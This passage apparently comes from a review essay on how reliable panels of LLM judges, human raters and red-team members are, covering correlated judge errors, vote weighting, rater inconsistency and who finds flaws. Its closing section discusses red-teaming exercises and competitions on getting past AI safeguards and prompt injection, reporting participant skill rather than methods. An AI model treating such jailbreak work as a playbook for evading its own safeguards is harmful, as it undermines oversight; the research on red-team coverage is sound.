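Changing the instructions didn't help either. When Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels or made the judges' answers more random, the panel still had 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the figure to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

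Shared mistakes are common beyond these nine models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied multiple-choice answers from two public collections, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong. This matters because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. In the smaller collection, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random errors. In the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of the excess agreement probably comes from plausible wrong answers that even unrelated models would tend to choose.

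Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. This may explain why picking the best judge in each family made Kohli's panel less independent.

Shared errors also distort the scores that judges give to other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, so a wrong answer counted as correct if the judge had made the same mistake. The judges systematically overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models, because they marked a correct answer as wrong whenever their own answer was wrong. Adding judges that make the same mistakes would not remove this distortion.

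### Asking one model several times

A developer can ask one model for several verdicts and take a majority vote, instead of using different models. Yang, Hou and Yang tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026) with models from two Chinese companies, using four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of a MiniMax model. Many of the tests used LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs of answers from which the judge must pick the better one.

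The team first checked consistency by swapping the order of the two answers. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, while the MiniMax models did so on 11.7% to 14.7%. More accurate judges tended to change their verdicts less often, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and the rate of changed verdicts across the eight judges. But even the latest MiniMax release changed about one verdict in seven because of the order.

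Repeated votes from the same model added little new information. Their errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, and at 0.7 they are equivalent to 1.3.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the smallest Qwen3 model, whose accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor example because the model did worse than a coin flip, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Their predictions for all the repeated-vote panels are more convincing. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second dataset, and using the measured correlation reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4. Part of this improvement is automatic, since the team estimated the correlation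 from the panels' own votes.

Panels that mixed different models also fell short of the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Panels that polled one model repeatedly had a more basic problem, because repeated votes mainly measure that model's consistency.

### Giving the judges unequal weights

If some judges are better than others, a weighted vote should beat a simple majority. Kohli tried three kinds of weighting on the panel of nine. One, the Dawid–Skene algorithm, needed no known answers. The other two used known answers, one to measure the judges' accuracy and the other to measure the correlations between their errors. He tested these two on items he had not used to set the weights.

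| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Dawid–Skene made the panel worse on MNLI, which can happen when judges make errors together. It gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, closing about 11% of the gap to independent voting, the best result for either of the first two methods. Weights based on correlations closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered the panel's score by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

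Weighting judges by accuracy was a weak test of whether weighting helps. Each judge's vote counted in proportion to its accuracy, so on MNLI the weights ranged only from about 0.64 to 0.72, which is close to an equal vote. A judge that guessed at random on a two-answer task would still have a weight of 0.5. The log-odds rule would give that judge a weight of zero, but Kohli doesn't report a test of that rule.

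A better weighting scheme can produce better verdicts even if Kohli is right that the problem lies in the judges' correlated errors and that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent opinion from about two effective votes. Following the best judge alone, which means giving that judge a weight of 1 and the other eight a weight of 0, would have raised accuracy on SNLI by 6.5 points. Balasubramanian and colleagues also made gains by modelling the dependence between judges.

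Weighting also helped in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026), in which nine small models answered 1,560 questions on subjects including science, law and arithmetic. A simplified version of Dawid–Skene estimated each model's reliability without known answers. Unlike in a normal vote, if a model was 60% sure of one option and 40% sure of another, both figures counted.

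An equal vote on the models' first choices was right about 63% of the time. Using their full probabilities instead added 8.4 points, and weighting the models added another 5.5, for a final accuracy of 76.9%. The best single model scored 75.0%, so the weighted panel's lead was small but probably real (95% confidence interval: 0.5 to 3.6 points).

How much weighting helps depends on the panel. An equal vote among Rozza and colleagues' small models scored about 12 points below the best of them, which left a lot of room for improvement, while Kohli's equal vote on MNLI already matched the best judge. Rozza and colleagues' models were also answering questions themselves, so the result may not carry over to judges that grade other models' work.

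### Larger panels of newer judges

The models in Kohli's experiment were old by late 2026. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 and Kimi K3, on the same three language datasets. Their panel was more than three times as large as Kohli's but still had only about two effective votes.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
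|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Average judge | 66.0% | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| Majority vote of all 32 | 68.6% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
| Best single judge | 72.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Majority vote of the five most accurate | 73.3% | 86.9% | 93.8% |

The full panel did worse than its best member on two datasets and better on SNLI, where Kohli's panel had done worse by 6.5 points. A panel of the five most accurate judges beat the best single judge on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Pooling can therefore improve on the best judge if someone first removes the weaker ones.

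Choosing members only by accuracy isn't ideal either. Li and colleagues started with the seven most accurate judges on SNLI, whose majority vote was right 85.9% of the time. Replacing the judges ranked fourth and sixth with those ranked 11th and 29th raised the panel's accuracy to 88.6%. The new judges were less accurate but made different mistakes. The gain is probably inflated, because the researchers searched 6,475 possible panels and tested the best one on the same items they used to select it. But they found similar improvements on the other datasets, including one about toxic comments.

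Choosing judges from different companies was again a poor substitute for measuring their errors. Panels with at most one judge per company had almost the same diversity of errors as random panels of nine.

The best judge's accuracy on MNLI barely changed between the two experiments, from 71.8% to 72.0%, even though the second used newer models. This suggests that the known answers partly limit the accuracy a judge can reach. A judge that chooses a minority answer for good reasons still counts as wrong, and if several judges choose it for the same reasons, their errors look correlated.

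Li and colleagues therefore also compared the panel's full split of votes with the split among the hundred people. If 60 people had chosen one label and 40 another, an ideal panel would divide in the same proportion. The panel looked better by this measure, which accounts for human disagreement, but its 32 judges were still worth only between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset. The team estimates that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than about four people.

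### Finding the best judge

Beating the best judge is a demanding standard, because researchers can't identify that judge without known answers. The judge can also look better than it is if they choose it and score it on the same items. Donghwan Kim (2026) examined this problem in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, using models that answered questions from three datasets. Kim formed every possible group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member.

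The majority vote beat the best member in 10%, 5% and 0.6% of groups on the three datasets. When Kim chose the best member using half of the questions and ran the comparison on the other half, these rates rose to 16%, 13% and 3%, so the original test had been somewhat biased against panels. But 200 to 290 known answers were still enough to find a member that the vote usually failed to beat. The groups often combined strong and weak models, which made voting look worse than it would in a carefully chosen panel.

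When judges are similarly strong, it hardly matters which ones are on the panel. In *SLMJury* (2026), the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best small judges all scored between 88.8% and 89.6%. The best panel scored 0.06 points higher than the best single judge. When judges debated before reaching a verdict, every group scored 0.7 to 3.3 points below its strongest member.

A judge that is best at one task may be bad at another. In the test of 32 judges, Grok 4.6 was the least accurate on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI. A developer who chose it for its AlphaNLI results and then used it for MNLI would have got 59.7% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for the full panel's majority vote. Developers who use known answers to choose a judge therefore need answers from the task it will perform. When they have none, or when the work keeps changing, a panel is a reasonable protection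 against choosing badly.

### Solving problems and marking open-ended work

Most of these tests asked for a label or a choice between answers. A task with many possible answers gives judges more ways to disagree. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four OpenAI models, including the recent GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, tried to identify the step at which an AI agent's work had gone wrong. All four chose the same step in only 8 of 70 cases. The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with the two older models, so the four judges behaved more like two groups with different biases. Unlike in Kohli's experiment, a model's lineage helped predict how it would judge. Agreement alone doesn't show which group was more accurate.

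Pooling judges has produced mixed results in open-ended scoring. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judges that score answers against written criteria, and found that taking a middle score from four judges beat the most accurate judge by at most 2.3 points. GradeLegal found a larger benefit when 27 models marked German law exams. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) report in *GPBam* that the pooled marks of several models matched the examiners' marks better than any single model's did, by up to 0.15 on a version of the kappa scale. One possible reason is that marks can be too high or too low, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

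Pooling helped most clearly when the members solved a problem themselves instead of judging someone else's answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B produce 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. One method took Qwen's most frequent answer. Another had a panel of four models from different companies solve the problem independently, and took the answer most of them reached.

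On 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, the panel's choice was right on 17 and Qwen's most frequent answer was right on 11. On 674 olympiad problems, the panel scored 72.6% and Qwen's most frequent answer scored 65.4%. When Qwen graded its own solutions and chose the highest-scoring one, it did worse than either method. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models in the same family and 0.47 for models from different families.

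These correlations are no lower than those among Kohli's judges, so independence alone can't explain the better result. The form of the answers also matters. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, and models that get it wrong often give different ones, so even two correct models can win the vote. When judges give yes-or-no verdicts, all the mistaken ones vote for the same verdict.

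The advantage shrank when models shared misconceptions or chose answers from a fixed list. When all four models agreed, they were right on 99.5% of problems in one mathematics dataset, but on only 77% of graduate-level science questions and 70% of a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Liu also concedes that the panel does not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability.

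## Evidence from human rating data without known answers

When people choose the better of two chatbot answers or score how harmful a request is, there is no answer key to check their ratings against. Researchers can still assess the raters by repeating a question, rewording it, or comparing raters with one another. Such checks have shown that many raters are inconsistent. The checks don't measure accuracy directly, but they give little support to the idea that a few strong raters make up for the weaknesses of the rest.

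### Checks that need no answer key

A repeated item tests whether a rater gives the same judgment twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who had chosen between pairs of chatbot answers judged some pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, including 74% of those where they had first called one answer much better and 59% of those where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test models.

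A simple model shows what 68% means. Suppose each rater has a usual answer to every question and gives it with probability q each time. The chance of getting the same answer twice is

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 68% when q is 80%. Such a rater departs from their own usual answer one time in five. Two raters with identical opinions and this much noise would also agree on only 68% of pairs, so people can disagree on almost a third of items without any difference of opinion. Real raters may remember their earlier answers, which makes them look steadier than they are.

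Researchers rarely check whether raters give the same answer when they see the same item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found only 56 papers that reported this check among more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. The check adds little to the cost of a study. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. On a job of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who clicks at random but too few to rank the other raters. For a rater who repeats 70% of their answers, the estimate would have a standard error of about ten percentage points.

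Rewording an item tests whether raters respond to its substance or its phrasing. In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, one rater scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 out of 100 for harm and a reworded version of the same request at 0.

Comparing a rater with other raters is the most common check and the hardest to interpret. High agreement may only mean that nearly every item had the same answer. Two people who checked test material for *PairPref* (2026) gave matching labels 97.75% of the time on one question, but they used one label so often that random labelling at the same rates would have produced 97.77% agreement. Their agreement therefore does not show whether they would notice the same exceptions.

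Raters can also change their minds together. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored texts for how subjective they were and later rescored some of them. Their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. Most likely, both had come to understand the task differently. Reporting only the final agreement would make them look more consistent than they were.

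### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. For PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 raters in the United States scored English prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. Using software that compares the meaning of sentences, the team found similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

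The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, so by this measure it is normal for raters to contradict themselves.

Both figures probably overstate the problem. In PRISM, the software matched prompts, but people were scoring the replies, and two replies to one prompt can deserve different scores. The paper's main table lists 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20%) as inconsistent, and only 65 of those 136 had the same reply both times. The 56.4% is closer to the 55% inconsistency rate in a pool of about 44,000 pairs.

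PluriHarms has a different problem, which is that its overall rate of inconsistency includes some sensible judgments. Only seven pairs of prompts were similar enough to use, and the researchers judged that in four of these one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, while its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. On these four pairs, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher 27% of the time, and the overall rate counts those scores as inconsistent.

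The other three pairs are a fairer test because they make the same request in different words. Even on these, 29% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

The team also examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored the same exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 cases to the rater having no real preference. For example, one person gave 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt. They attributed another 14 to raters weighing different considerations each time. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers inferred these explanations without asking the raters.

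### Inconsistency across the whole panel

To find out which raters were inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. They calculated the variance of each rater's scores within a theme and divided it by the variance of the same rater's scores on random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the rater has a settled attitude to the theme.

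The ratios formed a continuous spread, not the two clusters that should appear if a few bad raters caused the trouble. Age, politics, personality and other traits explained almost none of this spread. After allowing for these traits, lasting differences between raters accounted for only about 11% of the remaining variation in the ratios, while differences between themes accounted for about half. A rater who is steady on one theme may therefore be erratic on another.

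This is evidence against the idea that a few strong members make up for the rest. Cooke and colleagues found persistently weak experts in many of their panels, so excluding them could help. The PluriHarms raters include no obvious group to exclude. Their average ratio was also clearly below 1, so most raters' scores were more orderly than random ones. But equally consistent raters could still differ greatly in the quality of their judgment, which these data don't measure.

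The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two averages should have been about equal. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that giving all raters equal weight makes harm verdicts more permissive.

The gap may have another explanation, because the ratio also rises when a rater distinguishes between mild and serious prompts on the same theme. Someone who gives 95 to everything about self-harm looks perfectly consistent, while a more careful rater who gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 95 to a request for a dangerous method looks inconsistent. The stricter half may include people who react to a topic without considering the request. The 13-point gap shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show which half is right.

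The choice of raters can also change verdicts. The researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote, with scores above 50 counting as harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, their appendix says that 17 prompts flipped when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11%. The reported 18.6% roughly matches the two counts combined.

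Even removing half of the raters at random would flip some close verdicts, and the researchers do not report that comparison. They also do not establish whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

### Why it matters who gave each rating

A rater who is lenient on one item is usually lenient on others. If the data don't record who gave each rating, an analyst cannot account for this and will overestimate how much evidence the ratings provide.

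Suppose that five raters each score the same 200 replies, giving 1,000 ratings. Their leniency varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each rating also has random noise with a standard deviation of 20. The question is how close their overall average is to the average that a large population of raters would give these replies. The error variance is

10²/5 + 20²/1,000 = 20.4

which corresponds to a standard error of 4.5 points. An analyst who treats the ratings as if they came from 1,000 different people would calculate

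(10² + 20²)/1,000 = 0.5

and report a standard error of 0.7 points. The result looks more than six times as precise as it is. Adding replies hardly helps, because the same five people's leniency affects every one.

Pandita and colleagues measured the effect with real ratings from *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In the version they used, all 123 raters judged the safety of all 350 conversations. Such complete data are rare, since items usually get three to five anonymous ratings each.

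The team simulated two AI models. One reproduced the human raters' pattern of responses, and the other did the same with 30% of its responses randomly altered. They tested whether a sample of human ratings was enough to show that the altered model was worse. One analysis kept the same raters across all conversations, while the other drew a new set of raters for each conversation, as an analyst without rater identifiers would have to assume had happened. The table gives the p-values, where a lower value means stronger apparent evidence that the models differ.

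| Measure of performance | Number of ratings | Raters tracked | Raters not tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the most common label | 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| Average difference in the split of labels | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance between splits | 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.026 |

Ignoring the raters' identities made the evidence look stronger every time. When the researchers altered only 20% of responses, the accuracy measure reached statistical significance with 25,000 ratings if they ignored who gave each one, but failed to reach it even with 50,000 if they tracked the raters. In a dataset of online comments that people had labelled in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings the same measure needed to reach significance from 500 to 2,500.

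A developer with a few anonymous ratings per item could therefore report an improvement that a different group of raters would not confirm. Adding raters is often more useful than adding items. For the DICES measures in the table, the best results with tracked raters came from 40 or 100 ratings per conversation.

Small panels can still be useful. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found a single-rater reliability of only 0.24 for preferences between written answers and 0.31 for spoken ones. Reliability was moderate when three or four raters were averaged and good with about nine. With rater identifiers, an analyst can work out how much such an average depends on the particular raters included.

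### How TASTE reached 77% agreement

Experts can also disagree about quality when no answer key exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether language models can recognize good proposals for AI safety research. Its answer key had to come from experts' opinions, and the paper reports agreement at each stage.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated them, with four assigned to each question. Each researcher first scored each question's three proposals alone, from 1 to 5, and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores.

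The team measured agreement between researchers from different pairs, who had not discussed the proposals with each other. The first four rows of the table cover proposals that answered the same question.

| Judgments | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
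| The 92 comparisons in the final test | 77% |

In the original panel, researchers from different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. They may still have had some skill. If one of the two proposals is always better, two judges who err independently and are each right 62% of the time would agree on 53% of comparisons. A majority of eleven such judges would be right about 80% of the time, so even this panel could be worth pooling. But with 370 comparisons, 53% agreement is also compatible with pure guessing.

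Agreement between the pairs fell slightly after discussion, to 49% overall. It rose to 68% only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, about a sixth of the total. That figure is based on only about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly 12 points. Averaging the first scores of two discussion partners gave 57% agreement, so the conversation may have contributed something that averaging did not.

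For the final test, the team kept pairs of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The team treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. The two proposals in a pair could now come from different questions, which produced 166 comparisons. The team then limited each proposal to ten appearances, leaving 92 comparisons.

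To check each answer, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from someone who had not discussed it with the researcher who set the answer. The two scores, which could come from different people, favored the same proposal as the answer key in 77% of the 85 comparisons without a tie. Dropping a different set of surplus comparisons could have put the result anywhere from 70% to 82%. A stricter check, using only people who had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the 92 comparisons.

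The 77% therefore measures agreement on clear cases and is very weak evidence about the original panel. The answer key also represents only some of the panel's members. One researcher set 38 of the 92 answers, three together set 79, and four set none.

The researchers who set the most answers had not shown themselves to be better judges. Before discussion, the one who set 38 had agreed with the other pair 59% of the time, and two of the four who set none had agreed 60% and 58% of the time. All ten rates fell between 45% and 61%, a range no wider than chance would produce if the researchers had the same underlying rate.

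Selecting clear cases for a test is reasonable because its makers must be able to defend the answers. The best language model, Fable 5, matched the answer key 60% of the time, which suggests that it did worse than the experts on these cases, although the experts had discussed the proposals with a partner and the model had not. The experts' result also doesn't mean that a typical researcher working alone would choose the better of two typical proposals 77% of the time.

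### Separating error from dissent

The main objection to calling an outlying rater weak is that they may hold a different and legitimate view. Both kinds of disagreement occurred in the TASTE discussions. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 17% of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% a researcher did not know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can correct these errors.
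- In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, so neither had to be wrong.
- In 23%, they made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would work. One of them was probably wrong, but nobody could yet say which.

The rest involved confusing text, uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer the question, or other causes.

Showing raters some items twice can help separate noise from dissent. If raters agree with themselves and with each other at the same rate, say 68%, noise alone can explain the disagreement. If one rater repeats 95% of their own answers but agrees with the others on only 60% of items, the difference is stable and needs another explanation. The rater might hold a minority view or might have consistently misunderstood the instructions.

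The table shows what each check would normally find.

| Check | Careless answers | Steady misreading | Steady minority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Reworded items | Inconsistent | Usually consistent | Consistent |
| Agreement with other raters | Low | Low, unless others share it | Low |
| Review of the rater's reasons | Poor reasons | Reveals the misreading | Sound reasons |

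Agreement with other raters cannot separate the three. The Dawid–Skene algorithm cannot separate them either, because it counts any rating that differs from its estimate of the correct answer as an error.

Asking raters to explain their labels is more informative. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had people label whether one sentence follows from another and explain each label. In a second round, the raters judged whether each label and its explanation made sense. A label counts as legitimate variation if it has at least one valid explanation, even if few people chose it, and as an error otherwise. GPT-4, the best automated system they tested, did worse than people at finding errors. Raters may also reject a sound explanation because they don't share the view behind it.

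Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria. They also suggest a statistical test for items on which groups of raters disagree because they read the wording differently. These methods can reveal misreadings that repeated items don't, but they are too expensive for routine work.

A mistake that all raters make is harder to find. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material could shift a whole workforce's preferences in the same direction. Agreement checks would miss the shift because raters would still agree with one another. This is only a hypothesis, and the paper proposes ways to test it but has not yet tested it.

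### The case for keeping disagreement

The DICES dataset is designed to record any differences in how people from different backgrounds see safety. A larger version, described in *SimBench* (2025), contains 990 conversations and 173 raters, balanced between the United States and India. Separate ratings let an analyst check whether a "safe" verdict has support in both countries or only one.

Some disagreement between raters follows a pattern. *PluriHarms* reports that methods adapted to individual raters predicted harm scores significantly better than methods based on consensus, which would be impossible if the disagreement were pure noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency in the same data, but the two findings are compatible, since a person can have real opinions and still express them inconsistently.

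*Hidden Consensus* argues that choosing a single winner discards answers that most people would accept. Twenty people in Malaysia judged AI replies to 107 prompts about local life. Each prompt had three replies and three judges, who could accept as many replies as they liked. On 79% of prompts, at least two replies had majority support, meaning that two or more judges accepted each one. One set of replies won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

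The 79% doesn't show that people agreed on which extra replies were acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence. In one example, all three judges accepted practical advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two also accepted a reply that balanced moral principle against career obligations. A forced choice between these replies would have recorded one as the loser.

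Even if developers keep a record of every rater's opinion, they must eventually pool those opinions to decide what a chatbot should do. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose a way to make this choice openly. Their system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new item. A developer then specifies a jury, for instance by reserving half of its seats for members of a group that online abuse often targets. The system repeatedly fills the seats with raters who match the specification and averages each jury's predicted judgments. It reports the median of these averages and lets the developer explore how different juries would decide.

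This lets others see and dispute the decision about whose opinion counts. However, the simulated jurors learn from recorded ratings, so a juror modeled on a careless rater will be careless too. A developer would need to check the raters with repeated and reworded items before including them in the jury.

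## Records of who finds the flaws in red-team exercises

A red team normally counts a flaw as found if any member finds it, so weak members can't outvote strong ones, as they can on a judging panel, and adding a member never shortens the list of finds. But a long membership list can give a false impression of coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of the ways a system could cause harm. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) identifies coverage as the main aim of AI red teaming.

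### How one strong tester can carry a team

Suppose that 20 people independently test a chatbot that has a hidden flaw. One of them has a 60% chance of finding it, and the other nineteen have a 2% chance each. The team misses the flaw only if all 20 people miss it, which has a probability of

0.4 × 0.98¹⁹ = 0.27

The team finds the flaw 73% of the time. Without the strong tester, the other nineteen would find it only 32% of the time, because the chance that they all miss it is 0.98¹⁹, or 0.68.

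Twenty equally good testers, each with a 6.3% chance of finding the flaw, would also find it 73% of the time. If any one of them left, the team's chance would drop only to 71%. A developer can't tell which kind of team it has from the headcount and the team's success rate.

If the chatbot has 50 flaws of this kind, the strong tester finds about 30 and the nineteen weak testers add about six more. Six extra flaws are a poor return on nineteen salaries, but they may be worth the money if a missed flaw is dangerous. Headcount is a misleading measure of how thorough the search was, because it would take 46 testers who each have a 2% chance of finding a given flaw to match the strong tester working alone. If the strong tester knows nothing about chemistry, for example, the team has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a given flaw in that subject.

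### Attempts and skill in a 2022 red team

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) includes an early and unusually detailed record of who did what in a red-team exercise. Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to try to make its language models say harmful things, and they produced 38,961 attacks. About 50 of them (15%) made about 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else.

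These figures measure how much people worked, not how skilled they were. Suppose every attempt by every worker has the same 0.15% chance of exposing a certain flaw. Someone who makes 620 attempts finds it 61% of the time, and someone who makes 28 attempts finds it 4% of the time, although the two are equally skilled. The strong tester in the earlier example may simply have made more attempts.

Ganguli and colleagues therefore estimated skill separately. They used an automatic scorer to rate how harmful the AI model's worst reply was in each conversation. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each worker's results differed from the average, after allowing for which AI model the worker had faced, how harmful the worker's stated plan was and which website had recruited the worker. Some workers were particularly effective and others were ineffective.

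Workers who wrote many attacks did not necessarily write good ones. Most of the team earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so working faster paid better. Some workers produced many attacks with little thought by reusing one template with small changes.

The skill estimates have weaknesses too. The scorer learned what counts as harmful from the red team's own choices between pairs of replies, and most of those choices presumably came from the same prolific workers. People also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded, so a worker's success rate depends partly on who judges it. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations, the agreement score for their yes-or-no verdicts and the original workers' was 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

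Ganguli and colleagues mainly wanted to know which models were harder to attack, and their conclusions from the pooled results stayed the same when they allowed for differences between workers. The dataset's coverage of possible attacks was weaker. The researchers saw no attacks on the models' ability to write computer code, although the training data had included code, and their own informal tests found successful types of attack that were missing from the released dataset.

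### Skill distributions in security competitions

Competitions give a clearer view of individual skill because everyone faces the same tasks and the organizers can check each solution. In September 2025 two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, ran a ten-day contest with 11 tasks that involved getting past an AI system's safeguards. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 504 entrants registered, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved all 11. Any one of those 72 solved as many tasks as all 504 together. Citing the number of registrants would make the exercise sound bigger, even though 287 of them solved nothing.

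The paper also states that many players solved very little, which is misleading for the 217 active entrants. Their median was ten tasks out of 11, and the 93 who solved fewer than ten averaged about five. But anyone who tried and failed at every task counts as inactive, so these figures leave out the weakest players. The gap between stronger and weaker entrants was widest on the final and hardest task, which was solved by 73 of the 124 entrants who solved at least ten tasks, but by only one of the 46 others who attempted it.

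In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) compared contestants' results with their expertise at a 24-hour university contest. Its 17 tasks covered general computer security, such as cryptography, and contestants could ask an AI assistant for help. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and rated their own knowledge.

Among people with little expertise in either security or AI, 85% solved at most one task. Among those who knew little about security but had used AI on many security problems, 91% solved more than one. Security knowledge without AI experience seemed to help less, since two of the three people with that background solved at most one task, but three people are far too few to be sure.

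Team scores hid similar differences between members. One member of a high-scoring team of three earned 60% of its points but had attended only one earlier competition. A recruiter who looked only at competition experience could easily have passed over this person.

Teams of AI agents can be just as uneven. Tang and colleagues ran four agent programs on the same tasks, each with three different Claude models. The best combination scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams, while the same program with the weakest model scored 1,100. The agents generally did better than people, except at reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). A mixed team might therefore find more than people or agents alone.

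In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) also suggest that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results of their public competition.

### How much evaluators' finds overlap

Researchers have compared individual evaluators for much longer in user-interface design than in red-teaming. Interface evaluators look for features that will confuse or obstruct users. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) reports four experiments in which computer science students and readers of a computer magazine reviewed designs such as a telephone information service. The average person found 51% of the known problems in the easiest design and 20% in the hardest. Nielsen and Molich then pooled the problems found by randomly chosen groups and concluded that five people would typically find about two-thirds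 of the known problems.

If every problem in a design had been equally easy to find, groups of five would have found about 83% on average. They did worse because some problems are obvious and others are not, so extra evaluators mostly find the obvious ones again. In one design, 95% of people noticed that the system erased the telephone number they had just typed. In another, only 12% noticed that the menus were organized by the transport company's internal departments instead of by bus number.

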